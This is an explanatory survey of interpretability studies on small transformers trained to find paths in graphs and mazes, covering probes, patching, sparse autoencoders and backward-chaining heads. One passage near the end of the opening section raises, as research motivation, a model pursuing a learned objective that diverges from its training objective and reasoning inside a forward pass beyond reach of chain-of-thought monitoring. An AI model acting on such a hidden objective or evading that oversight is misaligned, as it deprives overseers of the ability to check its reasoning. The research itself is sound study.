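# Path-finding and graph search learned by transformers on synthetic tasks

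## The tasks, the models and the questions asked of them

Path-finding is the problem of getting from one point in a network to another along the links between points. An ordinary computer program can solve it in a few lines, but researchers also train transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to solve mazes and similar puzzles from examples alone. They use these puzzles because a program can supply the correct answer to any number of new ones, and because they can control exactly how hard each one is. The networks are also small enough to study in detail. Many have between one and twenty million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while a large language model has billions.

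### Graphs, mazes and search

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, and the links between them, called edges. A directed edge runs only one way. A path is a chain of edges from one vertex to another, and the shortest path is the one with the fewest edges. Reachability, or connectivity, is whether any path leads from one given vertex to another. The diameter of a graph is the largest shortest-path distance between two connected vertices, so it roughly measures how far a search may have to go.

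A maze is a graph whose cells are vertices and whose openings are edges. A 5 × 5 grid has 25 vertices and 40 possible openings. If the maze connects every cell and has no loops, it has 24 openings, and only one path joins any two cells. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained models on loop-free mazes and on "forkless" ones, in which no cell has more than two openings. They also tested the models on mazes with extra openings added at random, which can create loops and so more than one correct route.

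A small directed graph with two arms shows most of what makes these puzzles hard for a neural network:

1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5

1 → 6 → 7 → 8 → 9

The start is vertex 1, the goal is vertex 5, and the correct next vertex is 2. A graph like this, with separate arms of equal length leaving one centre, is called a star graph. This one has a diameter of 4 if paths must follow the arrows and 8 if they can ignore them.

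Breadth-first search explores such a graph in rings, visiting every vertex one edge from the start, then every vertex two edges away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The first path it finds is therefore a shortest one. In the two-arm graph the rings are {2, 6}, {3, 7}, {4, 8} and {5, 9}. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before it tries another. It might visit 6, 7, 8 and 9, reach the dead end, return to 1 and then visit 2, 3, 4 and 5. The path it finds may not be the shortest. Breadth-first search suits a mechanism that can process many vertices at once, while depth-first search makes one move at a time and so suits a model that writes out its moves in order.

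### From a graph to a sequence of tokens

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, the units of its vocabulary, whereas the edges of a graph come in no particular order. The usual solution is to list the edges in random order, add the start and the goal, and train the model to continue with the path. The two-arm graph might become:

`3 4 ; 7 8 ; 1 2 ; 4 5 ; 8 9 ; 6 7 ; 2 3 ; 1 6 ; start 1 ; goal 5 ; path 1`

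The input format varies from study to study. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) puts the goal before the start and gives each vertex two tokens, one for when an edge leaves it and one for when an edge arrives. Several maze studies use the software described in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (2023), which stores a maze as a list of connections and shuffles the list by default. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) trains its models on a version in which every cell has its own token, such as (1,3), and each connection takes up four tokens, including a closing semicolon. A loop-free 5 × 5 maze has 24 connections, so it needs 96 tokens before the start and the goal appear.

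A person can see that the tokens (1,3) and (0,3) name neighbouring cells. They are unrelated symbols in the model's vocabulary, so the model has to learn the grid's layout from the training examples.

Without shuffled edges, a model could learn that the answer tends to appear at a certain place in the list. The vertex numbers can also reveal the answer. In the example above, repeatedly adding one to the current vertex produces the whole path without any search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024) therefore assigned the vertex numbers at random after generating each graph.

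### What one forward pass has to accomplish

A forward pass is one run of the input through all layers of the network, and it yields one prediction of the next token. The model first turns each token into a vector. This vector begins the residual stream at that token's position, a running total that every layer reads and adds to. Brinkmann and colleagues write the update for position *i* at layer ℓ as

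x_i^ℓ = x_i^(ℓ−1) + a_i^ℓ + m_i^ℓ

where a is the output of the attention part of the layer and m is the output of a small feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, and it does so through units known as heads. For each position a head computes a query, and it compares that query with a key computed at every position it may look at. The better the match, the more of the information at that other position the head copies over. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To produce a longer answer, the model appends the chosen token to the input and runs again.

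To output 2 in the example, the model has to distinguish it from 6. The edges 1→2 and 1→6 look alike, and the two branches differ only in the edges that follow. One way to tell them apart is to work backwards from 5, looking up which vertex leads to 5, then which leads to 4, then which leads to 3. Each look-up depends on the result of the one before. A layer can only use what earlier layers have put in the residual stream, so these look-ups take up successive layers, unless the network does several in parallel and joins the results. An ordinary program can repeat a loop as many times as the graph requires, but a six-layer transformer has only six rounds of attention per token.

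A model that writes out the whole path still has to choose between the arms at the first step. Saparov and colleagues make this point about step-by-step reasoning in general, because a model may have to complete the search inside the forward pass that produces the next step to avoid a wrong turn. After writing 2, the model only has to follow the one available edge at each step. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, therefore ask their models only for the first vertex. The maze models of Ivanitskiy and colleagues show the same contrast. On forkless 6 × 6 mazes, where a start cell offers at most two directions, their smaller model chose the first step correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 97.3% at randomly chosen points between the two ends of the path.

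Very short arms may not test search. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) analyses a graph with two arms of two edges each, such as 3→7→2 and 3→6→0 with start 3 and goal 0, and describes choosing the middle vertex as requiring genuine planning. Xu and colleagues exclude arms of this length from their experiments because the right answer is the vertex listed next to the goal, which a model can find by simple copying. Their objection looks correct for the small case, but the 2026 paper also reports a mechanism similar to the one in the small case in a larger transformer on arms of four edges, where this shortcut is not available.

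Saparov and colleagues put a number on this kind of difficulty. They call it lookahead: how many steps a model must search from the start before it can tell the right first step from the wrong ones. Let P be the path from the start to the goal, and let S_1, S_2 and so on be the competing paths, which leave the start and share no other vertex with P. With lengths counted in edges, the lookahead is

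L = min(|P|, max |S_i|)

In the two-arm graph, |P| is 4 and the single competing path also has length 4, so the lookahead L is 4. The formula takes the smaller of the two lengths because a search can identify the correct next vertex either by reaching the goal or by ruling out the alternatives. If the goal were vertex 3, |P| and L would both be 2. If the goal stayed at vertex 5 but the second arm were only 1→6→7, L would also be 2, because two steps along that arm reach a dead end, which leaves vertex 2 as the only possible next step.

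Most random graphs are easy by this measure. In a sample of ten million random graphs with 41 vertices, Saparov and colleagues found that the lookahead was typically 1 or 2 and that values above 6 were extremely unlikely. A model can score well on such graphs with hardly any search, so the researchers built a second collection in which every lookahead up to a chosen limit is equally common.

### Looking inside a trained model

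Accuracy alone does not show how a model gets its answers, so many of these studies also examine the model's activations, the vectors it computes as it runs. They rely mainly on three tools.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a known fact out of the activations. Ivanitskiy and colleagues, for example, trained one probe for each cell and direction to report whether a wall stands there. A successful probe shows that the fact is present in a form that is easy to extract. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that this does not show the model uses the fact, which may be left over from earlier processing. A failed probe does not show that the fact is absent, since the probe may be too weak to find it. A more powerful probe, however, may infer features that the network never uses, a concern noted in *Probing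 Classifiers* (2021), a review of the technique. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. For example, two prompts can list the two-arm graph identically but name different goals, 5 and 9, so that the correct answers are 2 and 6. The researcher runs the first prompt and saves an activation, then runs the second and overwrites the matching activation with the saved one. If the output shifts from 6 towards 2, that activation carried information about the goal which the model uses. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two versions of the test. Copying from a correct run into a corrupted one shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way shows which are necessary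 to maintain it. The results can disagree when either of two heads can supply the information about the goal. Breaking one of them then changes nothing, and a researcher who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that the head is unused. A patching result also holds only for the prompts tried and the difference between them. In the example, patching would not detect a head that gathers the edges in the same way whatever the goal.

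A sparse autoencoder can reveal structure nobody thought to look for, whereas probes and patching both start from a guess about what the model represents. It is a second network trained to reconstruct an activation vector from a large set of features, with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero for any given input. The researcher then inspects when each feature is active. However, the features are not necessarily the model's own units. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of them stay the same when training starts from a different random seed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, on activations from real language models, partly random baselines matched fully trained autoencoders on the standard tests, including causal editing. Features are easier to check in maze studies than in most others, because the experimenter knows which openings each maze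 contains. Spies and colleagues also switched individual features on and off and observed whether the model's path changed.

### What a model could do, learns to do and does

A transformer can express a search procedure if some setting of its weights carries it out. Mathematicians can determine whether such a setting exists without training a model. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that, for depth-first search on dense graphs with N vertices, the size of a one-layer transformer (heads times width times numerical precision) must grow at least as fast as N², while a two-layer transformer can do the search with a size that grows as N log N.

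Learnability is the separate question of whether training finds such weights. The same work proves this separately and under narrower conditions, with the first layer fixed and the training examples following a specially symmetric curriculum. Saparov and colleagues also stress that although transformers that write out intermediate steps can in theory simulate any Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, this does not show that training will produce a transformer that searches. Xu and colleagues use a similar distinction, between representational capacity and strategy discovery, to reconcile reports of complete failure on star graphs with reports of success at much greater depths.

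A model that gives right answers may still not be searching. In the two-arm graph, naming any neighbour of the start is correct half the time. If the generator always made the wrong arm shorter, a model could score perfectly by choosing the longer arm without using the goal. Saparov and colleagues found a real shortcut of this kind in the first stage of their graph construction, where the start was the only vertex with no incoming edge and every other vertex had exactly one. They added vertices and edges to hide the pattern. Whether a model searches can also depend on the input. Brinkmann and colleagues found a model that works back from the goal when the path is short enough and relies partly on a rule of thumb when it is not. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines the same issue in chess by looking for effects of the fifth and seventh future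 moves on the network's current choice.

Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, are particularly interested in whether models search internally. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that training can favour a model that searches for a good answer over one that has memorised an answer for each situation. The objective guiding that search only has to agree with the training objective on the training data. The two objectives can differ in new situations, and good behaviour on the training examples is then a poor guide to what the model will do. Experiments on path-finding models address whether ordinary training produces internal search at all and how one would recognise it. They do not test for a hidden objective, because the models receive their goal in the prompt. Xu and colleagues have a more immediate concern. Developers hope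 to supervise models by reading their written reasoning, which works only to the extent that the models cannot do the same reasoning within a forward pass.

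## How maze-solving transformers encode the maze

A transformer receives a maze as a shuffled list of connections, so the connections for any one cell may be far apart in the prompt. A model that plans a route would plausibly first turn this list into a form that later layers can use. Researchers call this form a world model if it preserves the structure of the maze and the network relies on it to produce the path. They can check for the structure with a probe, but they have to intervene on the network to check that it relies on that structure. In maze studies, the probes came first, and a successful intervention followed about a year later.

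### Two maze solvers and their mistakes

The software behind this work builds a loop-free maze with a randomised depth-first search that opens a wall into each new cell it visits. According to *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*, the software can also open more walls with a chosen probability, and it finds the correct path with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025) describe a newer version in *maze-dataset*. It can write one maze as text in over 5.8 million ways, so researchers can check whether a finding depends on the format.

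Ivanitskiy and colleagues used the library to train many small transformers and closely examined two, which they named hallway and jirpy. Hallway has 1.2 million parameters in 6 layers and trained on 3 million forkless mazes, where the only real choice is which way to leave the start. It learned to predict every token in the sequence, including the shuffled connections. Jirpy has 9.6 million parameters in 12 layers and trained on 5 million mazes, many of them with forks. It learned to predict only the tokens of the path.

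The table gives their results on new 6 × 6 mazes. A legal route never passes through a wall, although it may double back or stop short of the goal. The "illegal arrivals" column gives the share of routes that end on the goal minus the share that are legal. This figure is a lower bound on the true share, because the subtraction also includes legal routes that stop short of the goal.

| Mazes | Model | Exactly correct | Legal | Ends on goal | Illegal arrivals (at least) | First step correct |
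|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forkless | hallway | 38.3% | 54.3% | 87.1% | 32.8% | 71.5% |
| Forkless | jirpy | 38.7% | 53.5% | 64.5% | 11.0% | 66.4% |
| Forks, no loops | hallway | 24.2% | 37.5% | 94.5% | 57.0% | 67.2% |
| Forks, no loops | jirpy | 82.4% | 84.0% | 99.2% | 15.2% | 86.7% |
| Extra openings | hallway | 24.2% | 49.6% | 92.6% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Extra openings | jirpy | 70.7% | 87.1% | 100.0% | 12.9% | 84.4% |

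Even jirpy, on the kind of maze it was trained on, reached the goal by going through a wall or making some other impossible move about 15% of the time. On 7 × 7 mazes, which are larger than the densely connected ones in its training data, fewer than a third of its routes were legal, but 98.4% ended on the goal. Both models learned where a path has to end more reliably than which moves the maze allows. Jirpy also did much worse on forkless mazes than on forked ones, although forkless mazes offer fewer choices. Its performance evidently depends partly on whether the maze resembles its training data.

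*Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on fixed 10 × 10 mazes to output an abort token after its path crosses a wall. Discarding answers with this token and sampling again raised the share of valid paths by 9.3 percentage points.

### A whole maze in one token

To find out whether jirpy holds a map of the maze, Ivanitskiy and colleagues probed the marker that opens the path. It is the last token of the prompt, so attention at that position can reach everything before it. With a separate set of wall probes for each layer ℓ, they counted a wall as present when

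R_ℓ · p_ℓ(x, y, side) > 0.5

where R_ℓ is the residual stream at that token and p_ℓ is the probe vector for one side of the cell (x, y). A 6 × 6 maze needs 144 such probes per layer. The probes worked best at layer 2 of jirpy's 12 layers, where they reconstructed whole mazes with only occasional missing or invented walls.

Some of that accuracy requires no information about the individual maze, because 24 of the 144 probes are for outer walls, which are always there. In a loop-free 6 × 6 maze that connects every cell, answering "wall" for every outer side and "open" for every inner one would be right 65% of the time. Jirpy's best probes averaged above 90%, so they did decode the layout of the individual maze. Accuracy fell again in later layers, perhaps because the network builds the map early and then turns it into a choice of next step, or because the later layers hold the maze in a form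 that a linear probe cannot decode.

The Tuned Lens gave similar results for the early layers. It uses a learned linear map for each layer to translate that layer's activations into those of the final layer, showing which next tokens the network favours partway through. Applied to the cells along 50 of jirpy's paths, it showed neighbouring cells gaining probability after the first layer. From layer 2 onward, neighbours connected by an opening became more probable than neighbours behind a wall.

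Part of the grid's geometry is present before the first layer, because training moved the token vectors of nearby cells closer together. These vectors are the same for every maze, so they can encode that two cells are adjacent but not whether a wall separates them. The model has to get the wall positions from the prompt.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues measured how much each attention head in the hallway model pushed the final prediction towards the correct next cell, then checked where the influential heads attended. Head 3 in layer 5, the last layer, attended overwhelmingly to cells one legal step from the current position, so they named it an adjacency head. A little of its attention went to cells three, five or more steps away by path. A neighbour behind a wall would lie at one of these distances, because any path between adjacent cells has an odd number of steps. The head therefore seems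 to favour neighbours on the grid and then discount most of those behind walls. Another head, in layer 1, attended to the marker that ends the goal description, and the researchers guess that it helps later heads find the goal's location.

The map was found in jirpy and the adjacency head in hallway, so these findings don't establish a single mechanism in which early layers build a map and adjacency heads use it to choose moves. The probes found no clear linear map in hallway at any stage of training, and hallway can follow corridors without one. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2024) call the evidence for adjacency heads preliminary in the version they published as *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*.

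Hallway and jirpy also differ in size, data and training signal, so the contrast between them cannot establish that solving mazes requires a map and following corridors does not. A wider sweep of models suggests a weaker link, since some solved mazes well without any map that a linear probe could find, although the very best did have one.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also trained probes on copies of each model saved during training. Jirpy's ability to solve new mazes rose sharply at certain points, and the probes' accuracy rose most at the same points. This resembles grokking, an abrupt jump from memorised answers to ones that generalise. The two should rise together if the map makes it possible to solve the maze, but they would also do so if some third change, such as better attention to the connection list, improved both separately, or if the map were a by-product that no later layer uses.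 The researchers call the timing "suggestive but incomplete evidence" of a causal role, and they never altered the map to see whether the path changed. Their poster, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, lists that test as a next step.

### Gathering each connection at its semicolon

Spies and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, ran the test in 2024 on two stronger models, Stan and Terry. Each has six layers and about 19 million parameters, and they differ mainly in how they represent token order. Stan has a separate trained vector for every input position and solves 96.6% of mazes. Terry solves 94.3% and uses rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so attention responds to the distance between two tokens rather than their absolute positions. Both trained on loop-free 5 × 5 mazes and more sparsely connected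 6 × 6 ones.

Each connection ends with a semicolon, and its two cells are one and three tokens before that semicolon. Three of Stan's eight first-layer heads and all four of Terry's attended from each semicolon to exactly those positions. After the first layer, the semicolon's residual stream contains both cells of the connection, even though the semicolon carries no information of its own.

Stan's heads split this work by cell position. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, every connection joins a light cell to a dark one. One head mostly attends to cells of one colour and another to cells of the other, so together they pick up both ends of a connection regardless of their order in the prompt. The third head divides its attention and sometimes does the job of one of the others. The division in Terry is less regular, with each head favouring certain cells in certain regions of the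 grid.

After about token 100, Stan's heads begin to attend five and seven tokens back, which is one connection too early. The connection list of a loop-free 5 × 5 maze ends shortly before that point, so Stan probably had little training on later semicolons.

Attention patterns show what information a head could move, but not what form it takes in the residual stream. Spies and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder for each model on the activations just after the first layer. They preferred this to a linear probe, which requires the analyst to guess in advance what the network represents. That guess can be wrong. For example, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* reports that an eight-layer transformer trained on Sudoku organises the board by rows, columns and boxes, rather than cell by cell as a human analyst would expect. When Spies and colleagues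 replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the models behaved as before, so the features had captured what later layers needed.

The researchers next had to find which features represented which connections. Comparing mazes with and without a given connection did not always work, because changing a connection often changes the correct path too, along with the features related to it. They turned to decision trees, which classify examples through a series of tests of whether a feature exceeds some threshold. For each connection, they trained a tree to determine from the features at a semicolon whether that connection had just appeared, using 10,000 examples split evenly between yes and no. The features the tree tested were the candidates for representing that connection.

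In Terry, one feature was almost always enough to identify a connection. Feature 250, for example, represents the connection between (1,2) and (1,3). In Stan, the trees needed two features, one specific to the connection and another, feature 1422, that appeared in the trees for every connection. The researchers interpret feature 1422 as a generic semicolon feature. A second autoencoder trained on Stan gave the same two-part code, so the split does not seem to be specific to one training run.

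Spies and colleagues suspect that Stan needs the generic feature because it does not fully separate information about the maze from information about token position. The two-part code may explain why earlier attempts to edit a maze with linear probes failed. A probe yields a single direction for each connection, and pushing the activations of a model like Stan along that direction would disturb both the generic and the specific feature.

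The heads and the features came from separate analyses, so the team checked whether they matched. They calculated the vector that Stan's three heads would write for each connection and compared it with the direction of the corresponding feature. The two matched very well, but only after the team mixed in the generic feature with a weight of −0.6, which they chose to give the best match. A second check did not depend on that choice. The team replaced each head's output at the semicolon, one head at a time, with its average output in 500 examples that lacked the connection. In Stan, the features for a connection weakened most when the team replaced the outputs of the heads that favour its cells. In Terry, the features also responded, but no clear pattern linked particular heads to particular parts of the maze.

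### Editing the maze inside the model

By editing these features, Spies and colleagues could change the maze a model appeared to be solving without changing the prompt. To add a connection, they set its feature to the highest value they had seen in a small sample. They had to do this at every semicolon because a connection that is not in the prompt has no semicolon of its own. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero. They ran 200 examples for each connection and scored only those the model had solved before the edit. An edit counted as successful if the model then produced the right path for the edited maze.

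In one example, switching on feature 250 made Terry's path go through the wall between (1,2) and (1,3). The 2023 work had no result of this kind. It shows that later layers use the connection features to choose the path, so these features meet both parts of the definition of a world model, at least in Terry.

Adding connections changed the path more reliably than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. However, every removal in Stan failed because the test starts from a maze with one more connection than usual, and Stan cannot solve inputs that long even without edits. The evidence for the asymmetry therefore comes only from Terry, a single trained network.

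The tests of adding and removing a connection also differed in other ways in Terry. Changing one connection can reroute a path only if there is another route, so either the original maze or the edited one must contain a loop. When the researchers added a connection, the prompt still described an ordinary loop-free maze, and only the edited activations contained the loop. When they removed one, the prompt described a maze with a loop, which Terry had never been trained on. The edits also differed in strength. An addition wrote a large value at dozens of semicolons, whereas a removal changed little except at the one semicolon where the feature had been active. Strength clearly matters, since additions mostly worked less well when the researchers used a fixed value of 10. A removal also leaves the two cell tokens in the prompt, and later layers may be able to recover the connection from them.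 Terry may well process the presence and absence of a connection differently, but these experiments cannot separate that from the differences between the tests.

Stan's additions are more informative. They worked in 35% of cases, and all of them gave the later layers more connections than a prompt within Stan's training length could contain. Stan would have failed if it had received the same extra connection as text, because the position vectors beyond its training length were never properly trained. Editing the features avoids those vectors. The 35% success rate suggests that the path-finding layers can sometimes handle a maze with more connections than Stan can process from a prompt.

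### Maps learned from walks

The prompts in these experiments list every connection, but Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, gave their models only a record of a walk on a 4 × 4 grid without walls, such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The two-letter names were new and random in each example, so a model could learn where "ef" was only by adding up the moves. The researchers used the architecture of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and trained it in three ways. The first model, called the foraging model, learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. The second saw a walk that visited all 16 vertices once and learned to write the shortest path between two of them. The third started as a copy of the second and was trained further on shortest paths, but was given random walks of 10 to 50 steps instead.

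Their main test erased the activations of all the earlier direction words at the input to a chosen layer and left the vertex names alone. If the network has already computed its position by that layer, erasing the directions should not reduce its accuracy. The foraging model had to complete loops of 4 to 12 steps by naming the vertex where the walk began. Its accuracy was near zero when the directions were erased in the early layers and 100% when they were erased at layer 8 or later. Probes also predicted a vertex's x and y coordinates poorly at layer 1 (an R² of 0.15, where 1 is perfect) and well at layer 8 (0.93), and the two coordinates lay along almost perpendicular directions in the activations.

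The foraging model completes loops of two steps, out and back, without using this map. It needs only the vertex before last, and heads in layer 1 attend to exactly that vertex. The model relies on reversing its last move when it has seen little of the grid. Its accuracy at predicting a valid next step was 100% after two or three steps, fell to 71% at around 11, and recovered to more than 96% beyond 30. Baumgartner and colleagues interpret the dip as the point where reversing no longer works and the model has not yet seen enough of the grid to use the map.

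In both shortest-path models, accuracy recovered gradually as the erasure moved to later layers. They seem to keep recomputing position from the list of moves instead of storing it once. They also generalized less well. The model trained on full 16-vertex walks solved every such problem but none with a walk of any other length. Further training on random walks raised accuracy above 97% for walks of 10 to 50 steps, but the model reached only 42.2% on 5 × 5 grids. The foraging model scored 98.3% on grids of that size, but its task there was much easier because it only had to make one valid move.

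Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that exploratory data encourages maps and goal-directed data encourages procedures tied to the path. But their comparison changes several things at once. The foraging model was trained on walks long enough to revisit most of the grid. It was also trained to predict every token, including the next vertex after each move, whereas the shortest-path models were trained to predict only the answer. The researchers acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism behind the shortest-path models' failure.

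Jirpy, Stan and Terry count against a general version of the conclusion, because all three trained on shortest paths and all three represent the maze. But a map means something different in their case. Their cell tokens have the same meaning in every maze, so training can fix the geometry of the grid in the token vectors, and the prompt supplies the connections one by one. What researchers found inside these models is a record of which connections are open. The foraging model had to infer coordinates that its prompt never mentioned. Shortest-path training might easily produce a record of connections without producing inferred coordinates. (A model that memorises one fixed graph in its weights can hold yet another kind of map.)

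A cleaner experiment supports the idea that a model can learn coordinates by predicting walks. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) analyses transformers of one or two layers trained on random walks that must reach a set endpoint after exactly 20 steps. The walker's position and the time elapsed determine the probabilities of all later steps, but predicting only the next step requires less information. The transformers still represented both position and time immediately after the first attention block, and later computation converted them into probabilities for the next move. This early representation was nearly the same whether the walks had one endpoint, two endpoints or obstacles. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time, predicted the walks equally well without forming such a distinct map, so the representation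 depends on the architecture as well as the data.

### From the map to a route

None of these experiments shows how a network uses its map to find a route. Hallway's adjacency head picks out the legal moves from a cell but not the one that leads to the goal. The foraging model has no goal, and on an open grid a model would not need to search even if it had one, because any step that reduces the distance to the goal lies on a shortest path.

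*From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) comes closest to describing both parts. Fang and Rajan trained a three-layer transformer to choose the best action from a given place, using a record of moves and rewards from exploring a new environment. In open 5 × 5 grids, the model's activations took on the layout of the grid as the record grew longer. By layer 2, a linear decoder could read the angle from the current place to the goal, and the model appears simply to move in that direction. In more than 60% of tests, it took shortcuts that the record did not contain.

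Direction does not help in a branching maze, so Fang and Rajan also tested the model on trees with 127 places. Only the six places on the way from the root to the reward require a left or right turn. Everywhere else, the best move is back towards the root. The evidence suggests that the model marks the remembered moves on this route by backward chaining, starting at the reward and spreading outward through successive layers. To choose a move, the model checks whether its current place is marked and, if not, heads for the root. Blocking its attention to the places in between did not harm its choice, and Fang and Rajan conclude that it does not plan a path at that moment. It has already done much of the equivalent work while processing the record.

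The layers of the maze models could divide the work in a similar way. The semicolons already hold the connections after the first layer, and later layers could mark the ones that lead to the goal before the model writes its first step. To confirm this, researchers would have to find partial results of a search, such as the cells within two or three steps of the goal, and show that altering them changes the route. Spies and colleagues did not trace how the remaining five layers in Stan and Terry determine the path.

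## Finding a path by stepping back from the goal

Brinkmann and colleagues traced how a smaller transformer finds a route through a tree from a list of edges. The model starts at the goal and moves back towards the start one edge per layer. Their explanation fits short paths very closely. On long paths, it covers the first four layers but only partly explains the last two.

### A model trained on trees

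In a directed tree, every vertex has exactly one incoming edge, which comes from its parent, except the root, which has none. A vertex with no children is a leaf. Brinkmann and colleagues used trees of 16 vertices with at most two children per vertex. Each prompt lists the 15 edges in random order, then gives a leaf as the goal and the root as the start. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal, which can be up to 15 edges long.

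The model has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters in total. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the exact path for 99.7% of 15,000 trees that were not in the training data. More than 10^17 such trees exist, so memorisation cannot explain this accuracy.

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, repeated the experiment with the original code and data and found two problems. The code scored tokens one by one instead of whole paths, and the program that built the trees attached the side branches in numerical order, so every child of a node off the main path had a higher number than its parent. With both problems fixed, a six-layer model still got 99.9% of paths exactly right, and they confirmed the original findings. The numbering mattered in a variant where one edge is missing and the model only outputs whether the root still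 connects to the goal. Accuracy there was 80–90% with the numerical pattern and 50–60% without it, barely better than guessing.

The six-layer architecture could in principle answer the yes-or-no question using the same backward steps, so the difference probably comes from the training signal. A full path includes both easy and hard predictions, and the last few vertices are easy because they are close to the goal. Maltoni and Ferrara found that their model learned to predict these vertices first and the more distant ones later.

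### One edge per layer

The two-arm graph from earlier is also a tree, with vertex 1 as its root. Its prompt would end with the goal, 5, followed by the start, 1. The model predicts the next vertex from the position of the final 1.

The first layer's attention head copies the first vertex of each edge to the position of the second, so the position of the 5 in 4→5 also encodes the 4. At positions from the goal onwards, the same head attends to the goal and so copies it to the last position. One head can do both because its attention depends largely on position, and the edges and the goal always occupy the same places in the prompt.

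Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads in the later layers deduction heads. A deduction head finds the edge that ends at the current vertex and copies the vertex where that edge starts. For example, when the current vertex is 5, the query at the last position matches the key at the second token of 4→5, and the head copies the 4 that the first layer stored there. An induction head, a common component of language models, works in the opposite direction by finding an earlier copy of the current token and retrieving the token that followed it.

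For the two-arm tree, the climb would go as follows.

| Layer | Edge found | Vertex added at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 5, the goal |
| 2 | 4→5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3→4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2→3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1→2 | 1, the start |

The climb has now reached the current vertex, so the right next move is to 2, the vertex found just before. Head 6 has nothing left to find and does not act as a deduction head. *Interpreting Planning in Transformers* (Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study from a research hackathon, suggested that the feed-forward networks detect the arrival and stop the climb, but this remains a guess. After writing 2, the model runs again and climbs from 5 to 2.

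The first layer only prepares the edges and the goal, so a model with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges this way. The six-layer model can climb five.

### Testing the climb

Linear probes support the account of the first layer. Brinkmann and colleagues measured them by F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. At the second token of an edge, a probe for the whole edge scored 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. At the first token it reached only 0.19, as expected, since a token cannot attend to later tokens. At the path positions, the score of a probe for the goal rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

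For the climb itself, the team used causal scrubbing, a method introduced in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. It tests an explanation of a network by making every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is right. In the two-arm tree, for example, head 3 should write the vertex two edges above the goal, which is vertex 3. If that is all it contributes, the model should still answer 2 when the head's output is replaced with its output from a different tree with a different goal, as long as vertex 3 is again two edges above the goal.

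Brinkmann and colleagues made such swaps for each head and calculated how much of the model's performance survived:

loss recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

L is the prediction error, measured for the altered model, a model that gives every token an equal score, and the original model. A result of 100% means the swap did no harm, and a negative result means the altered model does worse than the equal-score model. For paths of up to five edges, the results were close to 100%. On longer paths, the first four heads still passed this test, but swaps in the last two made the model assign high probability to wrong answers.

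A head with no influence on the answer would also pass this test, because any replacement would be harmless, so the evidence that the climb affects the answer has to come partly from other experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues had patched activations in a similar six-layer model, using pairs of prompts with the same tree but different goals. Replacing the activation at the goal token before the first layer strongly changed the choice at the fork. After the first layer, the same replacement had little effect because the model had already copied the goal. Replacing the activation at the fork's position then had a large effect. This fits a computation that starts from the copied goal and happens at the position where the model makes its prediction.

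Causal scrubbing has two other known weaknesses. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows with artificial examples that a wrong explanation can pass if the swaps help on some inputs and hurt on others, leaving the average unchanged. This is mainly a danger when the original model makes many errors, but the tree model makes very few. The method also cannot distinguish two mechanisms that compute the same thing from the same inputs, unless the explanation specifies the steps in between. The swaps therefore give good evidence of which vertex each head writes, but weaker evidence of how it finds that vertex. Brinkmann and colleagues could check edge matching directly in the weights only for the first two layers, because the feed-forward networks complicate the calculation after that.

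### Goals more than five edges away

Suppose the first arm of the example continued 5→10→11→12→13 and the goal were 13. The start would then be eight edges from the goal, and five steps back from the goal would reach only 4. The model still solves most problems of this kind.

Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model also climbs from other vertices at the same time, using positions they call register tokens, which hold no information the model still uses there. Some are punctuation marks, and others are the first tokens of edges, whose contents the first layer has already copied elsewhere. Each register token picks up a vertex in the first layer, and the model climbs from that vertex in the following layers, just as it climbs from the goal at the last position.

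By the end of layer 4 in the longer example, the last position would hold 13, 12, 11 and 10. A register that started from 10 would hold 10, 5, 4 and 3, and one that started from 4 would hold 4, 3, 2 and 1. These pieces overlap, so if the last two layers copy the registers' pieces to the last position, the model has a complete chain from 13 back to 1 and can choose 2.

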